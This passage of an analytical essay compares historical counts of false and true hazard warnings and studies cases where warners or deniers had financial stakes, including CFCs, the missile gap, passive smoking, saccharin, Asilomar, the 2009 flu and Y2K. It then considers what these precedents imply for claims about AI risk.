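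Hansen and colleagues published a reply the same year. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that classifying the cases is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They say they made their method transparent so others could repeat it, and that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main finding. The last point is weak, because a large sample reduces random errors but would not correct for a criterion that was too lenient across all 88 cases.

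Cox's objection casts more doubt on the 28 real risks than on the four false positives. If the evidence for a "real" risk turns out to be thin, the case moves to the "jury is still out" category. Calling it a false positive would require good evidence that the danger is absent, which Cox's argument doesn't provide.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that the number is also low because some industries deliberately manufacture doubt about hazards and complain of over-regulation. The lists they checked did reflect a point of view. Of the 88 cases, 28 cite a list of "unfounded health scares" compiled for the American Council on Science and Health. The Council argues in *Five Decades of Health Panics Surveyed by Science Group* (2004) that such panics are almost never based on good scientific evidence. But rejecting the critics' complaints because of who made them would be the genetic fallacy.

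### Why the counts disagree

Mazur found that 42% of warnings were false. Hansen and colleagues accepted only 4 of 88 cases, or under 5%, as false positives. Their cases came from people looking for false alarms, which should have made their share higher than Mazur's, so their definition of a false positive must explain much of the gap.

The two studies even disagree about the same events. The list of 88 cites Mazur for seven cases, and none of them passed the test for a false positive. One is the cranberry scare of 1959, which Mazur regarded as a false alarm but Hansen and colleagues considered unresolved.

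Mazur disagrees with Hansen and colleagues mainly about the burden of proof. Mazur asked what scientists had concluded after several decades. Hansen and colleagues asked whether anyone had shown with high confidence that the danger was absent, which is hard to do for a small risk. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If every suspected carcinogen had to meet a standard like that, almost no cancer warning could be judged false.

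The category counts show how much depends on these choices:

| Way of counting the 88 cases | False | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| False positives against real risks only | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, with unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| Original definition, with undecided cases counted as false | 36 of 88 | 41% |

The last two rows come close to Mazur's 42% only under strong assumptions. An alarm that nobody acted on may still have been true, and some of the undecided hazards will probably turn out to be real.

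The 5% also measures something different from Mazur's result. It is the share of critics' complaints that survived a strict check. Neither study started from a list of all precautionary regulations, which would be needed to learn how often such regulation is needless. Hansen and Tickner therefore overreach when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. The European Environment Agency's earlier collection consisted of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings, so its size cannot show how common such cases are.

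The study's explanation for the low number of mistakes also weakens its advice. According to the study, courts, cost-benefit rules and fear of industry already make regulators slow to act on uncertain evidence. If so, the few mistakes it found were made by regulators who were slow to act. Regulators who acted sooner would prevent more harm but also make more mistakes, and the 88 cases don't show how many more.

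The third count shows how much the result can depend on the choice of cases. Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong collected 71 suggested parallels to the alarm over climate change in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript (Green, 2011), and kept 26. Each had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, support from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate and predicted that the climate alarm would also prove false.

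The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, checked the two cases he knew best. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, which he had studied in the 1990s. Scientists believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, but Green and Armstrong had coded the warning as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Hansen and colleagues list radon as a real risk. The other case was the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman thought the experts had concluded there was no effect, but Hansen and colleagues still considered the evidence on electromagnetic fields unsettled.

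Green and Armstrong also reported that governments had acted in 23 of the 26 cases, so the absence of a disaster in those 23 is poor evidence that the warnings were false alarms.

### The warnings and dangers that are missing

All three counts leave out warnings that attracted little attention. Lawless's 45 cases had all caused public concern, and his team chose them without strict criteria. The team also excluded most workplace dangers, such as mining disasters, where a warning would often have been right. According to a review that Mazur's publisher quotes, no comparable study exists of warnings that nobody hyped or heeded but that later proved true.

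People probably forget false warnings more easily than true ones. After a disaster, journalists and lawyers search for anyone who saw it coming, but few people search for old predictions of harm from a product that turned out to be safe. Here is an invented example of what this does to the figures:

| | Dangerous technologies | Harmless technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 950 |
| Somebody warned | 40 | 60 |
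| People remember the warning | 30 | 20 |

Of all the warnings, 40% were true, but a historian who counts only the remembered ones will find that 60% were. Someone who collects famous scares will instead find mostly false warnings, because people soon stop calling a true warning a scare.

The ten dangerous technologies that nobody warned about don't appear in either figure, but they affect how reassuring the absence of a warning should be. In this example, a technology without a warning has about a 1% chance of being dangerous (10 in 900). None of the three studies can supply the real percentage, because they all started from cases where someone had raised an alarm.

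The samples are also small. Even if Mazur's 31 cases were a random sample of all health warnings, the share that proved true could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the cases are not random. With so few cases, his finding that hype made no difference doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

### What the rates mean for a new technology

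Mazur's figure is most useful for warnings like those he studied, which were public controversies about harm to health from products already in use. Someone who hears that a popular chatbot is making some of its users mentally ill could reasonably start near even odds and then look at the evidence. More than half of Mazur's scares were justified, so it would be a mistake to start near zero because "there is always a scare about something new." His results also give little support for assuming that a widely reported danger must be real.

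The same grounds don't justify giving AI extinction a 58% chance, because most of the hazards in Mazur's study could harm only a limited number of people. Gelman makes a similar objection to comparing climate change with radon or power lines, whose possible damage is clearly limited. He still thinks smaller precedents can inform estimates of larger risks if the model makes the extrapolation explicit. For AI, this would mean separately estimating the probability that models misbehave, that people fail to correct them, and that the failure spreads far enough to kill everyone. The historical rate could help a little with the first estimate, but hardly at all with the last.

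Most of Mazur's cases also concerned things that already existed. Scientists could feed cyclamate to animals or measure mercury in fish. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's warning about losing control of AI depends on systems that nobody had built when they wrote it, so researchers cannot yet gather some of the kinds of evidence that eventually settled most of the older disputes.

No historical list can include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it. Every past prediction of extinction has failed, but this would be so whether such predictions were usually foolish or humanity had been lucky. The failures are good evidence against a claim that extinction was nearly certain by a date that has passed, but much weaker evidence against a claim that a new technology carries a 10% risk of extinction.

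Mazur's best clue, the source of a warning, is also hard to apply to AI. He could separate scientists at recognised institutions from advocates and officials, but much of the leading AI research now takes place inside companies that sell the results, and some of the scientists who do it also sign public appeals. A measurement that Anthropic publishes in a technical paper resembles the scientists' warnings, which proved true more often in his study than advocates' warnings did. When the same researchers call for a slowdown, they are acting more like advocates.

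## Past cases in which the warner or the denier had money at stake

The counts of past warnings compare scientists with campaigners and officials but don't separate speakers who had money at stake from those who had none. Individual cases from the last century help fill this gap because later research has mostly settled whether the danger was real.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or far smaller than claimed |
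|---|---|---|
| **The speaker gained by warning** | DuPont on ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1986 | The US Air Force on Soviet missiles, 1957–61 |
| **The speaker gained by denying** | Cigarette makers on passive smoking | The diet-food industry on saccharin, from 1977 |

The table deliberately has one example per box, so it shows that every combination is possible but not how common each one is. Two other cases, a pause in gene-splicing research and the 2009 influenza pandemic, fit none of the boxes well.

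### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's conduct over the next two decades, partly with the help of company officials.

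DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years, and a spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the US economy. The company also had some legitimate grounds for doubt. In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10% or more to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

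By then CFCs had become a poor business. Consumer pressure and then regulation had ended most aerosol uses in the United States, and the surplus capacity kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them, but they would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September the company publicly supported international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by 2000.

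DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s but had not asked for limits then, so profit alone does not explain the change. British researchers had since discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, in 1985, although nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it. DuPont's managers also expected strict American regulation if they did nothing, and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the science, the politics and the money were all necessary. Their account of the European producers supports this. Those companies had the same long-term interest in substitutes, but they suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and accepted limits only reluctantly.

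The decisive measurements came after DuPont had changed sides. In 1987 research aircraft found chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, which tied the ozone loss to chlorine. In early March 1988 DuPont still wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's paper. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

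A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. That may be true, but there was little need to discuss them, because the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Its later statements also matched the state of its products quite closely. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such industry predictions. By 1991, when its substitutes were further along and the news from the Arctic was worse, it was urging the US government to phase out CFCs faster. Meanwhile, it defended HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone but much less.

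DuPont's motive for supporting limits on CFCs in 1986 was largely commercial, but CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the danger because of the motive. DuPont also gained less than it wanted, because Congress taxed its windfall profits on CFCs and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a DuPont product.

### The missile gap

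The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, which politicians called the missile gap. The US armed services produced most of the intelligence on Soviet forces, and they could expect bigger budgets if the threat was large.

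In 1960, the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and the Navy forecast about 50, and the CIA's forecast was in between. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) notes that the worst exaggeration came from the service most likely to benefit. The encyclopaedia article *Missile gap* says that by September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25. The Air Force's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least eight, and the Army and Navy's by a factor of at least two. Later accounts put the number of operational launchers at about four.

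Some details complicate the explanation that self-interest shaped these forecasts. The Army and the Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money, so they had their own reason to doubt that the country needed a huge missile programme. Their lower forecast may have been a biased guess that happened to be closer to the truth. In an earlier estimate, published in the U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Army and Navy had given a much higher figure of about 140 missiles. The State Department's intelligence chief, whose department had no missiles to buy, expected closer to 200, as the Air Force did.

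Fear and ignorance were enough to mislead even people with no budget at stake. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bluffed that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that year. British intelligence made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw material, so the American numbers were not the only possible reading of the evidence. But the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles, so being outside the Pentagon's budget battles did not make them reliable in general.

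The CIA also has an interest in this history. It published Bird and Bird's account, in which the agency's technology eventually corrects the military's mistakes. Its internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression made by Soviet successes.

Satellite photographs settled whether the missile gap existed. The American U-2 spy plane had photographed the Soviet test sites, but not most of the places where operational missiles might be. In August 1960, the first fully successful flight of the Corona satellite brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights together. Analysts still needed months of further flights, because finding no missiles in one region didn't rule them out in another. In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through the pictures with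 his deputy, who strongly believed in the gap. They found none of the large launchers. McNamara said in February that there was no evidence of a big Soviet effort to build ICBMs. His statement is good evidence because it was awkward for him to make, since President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap only months earlier.

### Tobacco and passive smoking

Cigarette makers had a strong financial reason to deny that smoke harms people who don't smoke, since bans in offices and restaurants would reduce sales. Outsiders learned how extensively the companies had planned their denials only when lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of internal documents. Bero draws on these records in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. In 1978 a polling firm advised the industry's trade association that the long-run "antidote" to the passive smoking issue was credible medical evidence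 that the practice is harmless. Notes from a 1988 meeting describe Philip Morris's plan for teams of scientists around the world who would "keep the controversy alive".

Some of the tobacco industry's research was dishonest. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and did not publish its findings that smoke from the burning tip of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Another industry-funded study concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking, but congressional investigators later found altered and fabricated data in it.

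Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how closely scientists' conclusions followed their funding. Their 1998 study covered 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the main results:

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
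| Without such ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

After Barnes and Bero controlled for other factors, including an article's quality, year and peer review status, only the ties predicted its conclusion. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who funded them.

The BMJ wrote that authors with ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, a widely repeated figure that is a ratio of odds. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 with ties and 10 to 65 without, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment for other factors. In terms of probability, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that verdict (94% against 13%), which is still a very large difference.

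The same numbers can show how much a reader should have learned from a reassuring review. Passive smoking is harmful, so these shares are rates of false reassurance. Even if a reassuring review were certain when smoke is harmless, the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" would be only 1/0.94, or 1.07, for authors with industry ties and 1/0.13, or 7.5, for the others. For a reader in 1990 who thought passive smoking equally likely to be harmful or harmless, one reassuring review from authors with ties should have raised the probability of "harmless" from 50% to at most 52%, while one from unconnected authors could have raised it to as much as 88%.

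The industry could have produced this pattern without changing anyone's mind, by picking scientists who already doubted the danger and paying them to write. The effect on a reader is nearly the same, because the review's conclusion would have been "not harmful" in either case. Bero's research had funding from the American Cancer Society and a University of California tobacco research programme, which presumably did not want a finding that smoke was safe. But readers can easily check her count against the published reviews, and the companies' documents support her account of their motives.

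Independent studies of disease settled whether passive smoking was harmful. A large European study, published in 1998, found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, combined 16 meta-analyses and found significantly higher risks for eleven diseases or health problems, though not for eight others. When the tobacco industry attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessment of passive smoking, the agency accepted some of the criticisms as valid and improved the report, but did not change its conclusion.

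Research on electronic cigarettes shows a similar split. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 8% of those funded by the tobacco industry. "Potential harm" is an easy standard to meet, so this gap doesn't show how dangerous the products are.

### Saccharin

In 1977, when saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, a Canadian study found that large daily doses caused bladder cancer in rats. A 1958 US law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in humans or animals, so the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban that March. Time reported that diet drinks made up 15% of the soft-drink market and were its fastest-growing segment. The industry fought the ban, and many of its customers thought the ban was silly. Congress suspended it and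 required a warning label instead.

The industry's claim that saccharin was safe for people was right, as far as anyone can tell. According to OEHHA, California's health hazard assessment agency, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency concluded in 1999 that the rats' tumours depended on the composition of their urine, which differs from that of humans. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. The official responsible also noted that people had used it for decades without cancer rates rising, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*.

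Nobody could have known this in 1977. Sceptics at the time mostly mocked the enormous doses the rats had eaten, but saccharin was eventually cleared because of a difference between rats and humans. The makers were therefore right before they had good evidence, as a tobacco company would have been if passive smoking had turned out to be harmless. The same official still called the original listing "prudent", and cancer in animals was a reasonable ground for caution.

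Industry pressure also helped bring about the later verdict. Diet-food companies began lobbying for delisting in 1997, and a scientific board that advised the government voted 4–3 against delisting that year. Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued in CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that saccharin had caused cancer in several organs in animals, and that the best human study had found a link with bladder cancer. His group campaigns against food additives, so clearing saccharin would have been awkward for it. The cancer agency's category, "not classifiable", is also weaker than declaring saccharin safe. Still, Hansen and Tickner, who were very reluctant to call any warning a false positive, accepted that this one was.

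In 2003 a group of companies that sell low-calorie products asked the Environmental Protection Agency to stop treating saccharin as hazardous waste. The agency did not agree until 2010. KUNC's *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010) recounts that the health bodies the agency had originally relied on had all changed their minds by then. Anyone who took the companies' motive as proof that saccharin was dangerous would have been wrong for 33 years.

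### The biologists who paused their own research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. They worried that bacteria given genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Most of them worked in the field and wanted to do such experiments themselves.

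About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments with greater suspected risks. They ruled out a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience and experiments reassured biologists. In one test, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

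No known epidemic has come from this kind of research. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the letter, soon decided that the dangers were imaginary and the restrictions a waste of time. Berg continued to defend the pause, arguing that it had won the public's trust and let the science proceed, when the alternative might have been hostile legislation. Both could accept that the feared organisms never appeared, and they disagreed mostly about whether the pause was wise.

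By pausing, the signatories gave up months of work in a very competitive field, which is good evidence that they were worried. They also stood to gain, because politicians were less likely to write the rules if scientists did, and the meeting spent little time on subjects such as biological weapons that might have invited outside control. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic technique, and in November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on it. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. These interests do not make the letter insincere, but its warning came from people with a large stake in gene splicing and seems, in hindsight, to have greatly overestimated the danger.

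### The influenza pandemic of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on June 11, and governments bought large quantities of vaccine and antiviral drugs. The outbreak was much milder than many people had feared.

A year later Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in a BMJ investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), that scientists who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from it. Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying the scientist who wrote the section on antivirals for lectures and consulting. The WHO had not disclosed these ties in the guidance. It had also kept secret the names of the emergency committee that advised it during the pandemic, so outsiders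 could not check the members' interests. Critics added that the WHO had removed the words "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website weeks before it declared one.

A committee of outside experts reviewed the WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the standard study of the 1976 swine flu programme. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. It said the deleted phrase had never belonged to the formal definition. But it criticised the WHO for secrecy about the emergency committee and weak handling of conflicts of interest. Some critics were unimpressed because the WHO had convened the review itself.

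The two accounts can be reconciled. Cohen and Carter showed that advisers had undisclosed ties, and the review found no sign that those ties had altered the decisions. Virologists with no funding from Roche could also see that a new virus was spreading between continents, which was what the WHO's definition of a pandemic required. The WHO described the pandemic as moderate on the day it declared it.

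Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the pandemic, but researchers estimated years later that it had killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. Seasonal influenza kills between 250,000 and 500,000 people a year, according to a WHO figure that Hansen and Tickner cite. The pandemic killed many more young people than seasonal flu does, so comparing deaths alone understates the years of life lost.

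The advisers' ties to Roche cast more doubt on their advice about Tamiflu than on their warnings about the virus, because Roche sold the drug and had no influence over the virus. In 2014 a review by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and that there was no good evidence it kept people out of hospital. Governments would have done well to trust the virologists about the outbreak but get advice on stockpiling from people without ties to Roche.

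### How well interest predicts claims and facts

Barnes and Bero's study is the only one of these cases with enough speakers for a statistical comparison, and it shows a very strong relationship between interest and claims. It concerned a single fact, the harm from smoke, which was the same whoever wrote about it. DuPont's statements also changed with its commercial position, although the evidence was changing too. The missile gap fits this pattern less well, since people with no missiles to sell also made high forecasts. The European CFC producers also fit it less well, because their statements did not at first match their long-term interest.

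A speaker's financial interest was a much worse guide to the truth. A rule of "believe the opposite of what pays the speaker" would have worked for cigarettes and Soviet missiles, but failed for saccharin and for CFCs after 1986. These examples were chosen to fill a table, so they can't be used to calculate how often the rule works. Companies that wrongly deny a danger, as the cigarette makers did, may well far outnumber those that rightly deny one, as the saccharin makers did, because a company usually hears about a danger only after somebody has found evidence for it.

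Interested parties did best where outsiders could not measure what was in dispute. The Air Force's forecast lasted until satellites could photograph the launch sites, and the tobacco companies could keep demanding more research while there were few studies of disease. Some of the people behind the measurements also had interests. The CIA, which ran the Corona satellites, was a rival of the Air Force, and a DuPont scientist sat on the panel that confirmed the loss of ozone. But photographs and ozone readings left much less room to choose a convenient answer than a forecast or a literature review did.

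### How far the cases apply to AI

AI companies can gain both by warning people about a product and by reassuring them about it at the same time. None of the companies in the table gained from both at once, so each past case is a good comparison for only some of AI companies' claims.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI with tobacco. Tobacco executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and chose to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research. He argues that AI executives distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes by talking about the end of civilisation. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 but did not observe one. That September, the president of the European Commission also spoke of extinction while praising the voluntary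 rules that AI companies had designed, and some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

Politicians' alarm at ChatGPT could also explain this sequence, and many of those who signed the March letter were academics with no AI company to protect. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the present-day harms that he thinks the warnings displaced. He is right that the strategy would be unusual, because an AI company that warns about advanced AI is still trying to build and sell it. DuPont stressed the danger of CFCs only once it was preparing to replace them, and the Air Force warned about another country's missiles.

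Tobacco is the better comparison for reassurances about present products. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a March 2026 trial that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Like Philip Morris, AI companies hold internal test results that outsiders can't see. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published embarrassing incidents that a cigarette company would probably have hidden. Barnes and Bero's count would also be harder to repeat for AI, because a researcher with Anthropic shares might have reasons to favor either side, depending on the claim.

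The saccharin case is a reason not to dismiss such reassurances automatically. Researchers often test AI models in artificial situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, a little like feeding rats huge doses of sweetener. When a company replies that its model would not behave that way in ordinary use, it may be right, but checking this requires learning what caused the behaviour in the test. The analogy fails for future AI systems because, unlike saccharin, they have no decades-long record of safe use.

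The missile gap is the closest parallel to claims about foreign AI rivals. A company that wants fewer restrictions or more public money benefits if officials believe that China is about to overtake the United States. Chinese developers, like Khrushchev, may also enjoy looking stronger than they are. Anyone can test a rival's released models, but not its unreleased ones, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are training.

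DuPont's case applies to a company that asks for rules and offers a safer product than its competitors. Such a company may have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger. But DuPont's substitutes removed most of the hazard, whereas a careful AI company's next model could be more dangerous than its last simply because it is more capable.

The biologists' pause is least useful as a precedent for a general halt in AI development. It covered a short list of experiments, in laboratories that relied mostly on public grants and had no customers. Biologists could also test their fears with inexpensive experiments on mice. A narrower agreement among AI developers, such as postponing one kind of training run until they have tested a particular safeguard, would be closer to what Berg and his colleagues achieved.

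The 2009 pandemic is most relevant to the outside experts whom governments and companies ask to judge AI models. Many qualified experts have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access, just as many influenza experts had worked for drug companies. Excluding them all would leave few competent judges. The WHO would at least have avoided much of its trouble if it had published its advisers' names and interests in advance.

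## Warnings that were heeded and then looked unnecessary

Experts' warnings of disaster led governments to restrict CFCs and the United States to vaccinate millions of people against swine flu, and neither disaster happened. The CFC warning was true and the swine flu warning was a false alarm, but anyone who looked only at the outcomes would have had trouble telling them apart.

### The preparedness paradox and two similar ideas

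In the preparedness paradox, people mistake successful preparation for the absence of danger. Suppose a town builds a sea wall, a storm comes, and only a few cellars flood. Residents who conclude that the storm was weak and the wall a waste of money are making this mistake only if the storm would have done serious damage without the wall. Accusing doubters of falling for the paradox therefore doesn't show that a danger was real, because the accusation assumes it.

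A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. A self-defeating prophecy changes events, while the preparedness paradox concerns what people believe afterwards. Each can occur without the other. A town might routinely build a wall, without any prophecy, and its residents might still decide later that they never needed it.

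A warning that states its conditions can still be true after people act on it. If a town builds a wall and the wall works, "the town will flood" turns out to be false, but "the town will flood unless it builds a wall" can still be true. The second form is fairer to the person giving the warning but harder to check, because once the town has built the wall, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

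The prevention paradox is a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. He noticed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million have a 5% chance of a heart attack, and the other 990,000 have a 0.2% chance. The high-risk group will have about 500 heart attacks and everyone else about 1,980. A measure that slightly lowers everyone's risk may prevent more heart attacks than treating the high-risk group, although it does little for any one person. Nobody in this example is mistaken about whether the danger is real. People confused the two terms during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the German virologist Christian Drosten, among others, used "prevention paradox" for the public's doubts about restrictions that had worked.

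### Evidence that can separate the explanations

"Nothing happened because we acted" and "nothing happened because there was no danger" predict the same outcome. How much a quiet outcome reveals depends on how well people prepared. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or absent, and then sees no harm. If the danger is absent, a quiet outcome is certain. The other probabilities here are invented:

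| Preparation | Chance of a quiet outcome if the danger is real | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 9% |
| Patchy | 0.60 | 38% |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 49% |

If preparation was patchy, a quiet outcome is a modest reason to think the danger was absent or smaller than people feared, but it is almost no evidence either way if preparation was thorough.

Better evidence has to come from elsewhere:

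| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Places that did not act | Whether harm follows when people do nothing | They may have been less exposed, or other people's precautions may have protected them |
| Defects found during the repair | That the fault existed | Many faults would have done no harm |
| Physical models | How much harm would have followed without action | The result depends on the assumptions |
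| Partial failures and near misses | What happens when preparation falls short | Minor failures may say little about the worst case |

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the early decades of computing saved memory by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read the year 2000 as 1900. A pension system might then calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. By the late 1990s, many people feared that failures in banks, power grids and telephone networks would trigger one another on January 1, 2000. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, later said it had been clear that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did more than they had by early 1998.

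The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, and estimates of worldwide spending went as high as $500 billion. Very little broke on January 1, 2000.

#### The case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the spending specifically on the Y2K bug was unproductive. He accepted that a few "mission-critical" systems, such as an aeroplane's navigation system, had to work continuously and needed repair in advance. For nearly everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means correcting faults only after they appear, as organisations do with most software bugs.

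His best evidence came from places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians worked mostly on critical systems. That November, a British organisation called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy came through about as well as Britain did. Schools and small firms that had not prepared also reopened in January with few problems. They are a useful comparison because they used the same power grids and banks as the organisations that had prepared, although their own computer systems were simpler.

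Quiggin also thought the outcome was predictable by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and some were poorly prepared. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many later. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero such failures.

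The absence of critical failures in 1999 is a weak basis for a precise forecast. If the expected number that year had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's ratio would then imply five or six more to come. Five or six failures are far from the end of the world, so Quiggin's argument works well against the most frightening predictions. It works less well for the chips built into machines such as lifts and power stations. Gartner expected their failures to cluster at the new year, so a quiet 1999 was a poor test of them.

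#### The reply

Defenders of the Y2K repairs say that the unprepared benefited from everyone else's work. An article in The Conversation argues that software companies distributed fixes worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under United Nations auspices, reported that the price of repairing business software fell from between $1 and $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies, as automatic tools improved. Late starters could also learn from earlier tests which machines they could safely ignore.

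Some countries that seemed to do little about Y2K probably did more than was apparent. The US Senate's special committee on the problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that outsiders had underestimated how much repair took place in the last two months of 1999, and how much multinational companies did in the countries where they operated. Other organisations set their clocks back or switched to manual operation for the night. Countries also had little reason to admit failures. The committee counted 32 that reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many incidents there.

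Quiggin answered some of this. If the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that somebody had to check one by one, he argued, borrowed knowledge could not have saved Italy. And if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. His second answer is a good criticism of Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the bug was harmless, because somebody had to develop the tools before anyone could borrow them.

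The international centre's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The centre said that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, but the index already accounts for the number of systems. Cheaper tools might explain much of the remaining gap, but a factor of 159 is hard to explain unless some countries did too much or others were lucky.

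#### Faults found and failures that got through

Y2K repair teams did find real faults. When Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, a software engineer replied that his team had found bugs in systems used by pathology laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples perish, so a laboratory that stops for two days can't catch up later. This is one person's unverified recollection, but he named a specific system and explained how a failure would have hurt people.

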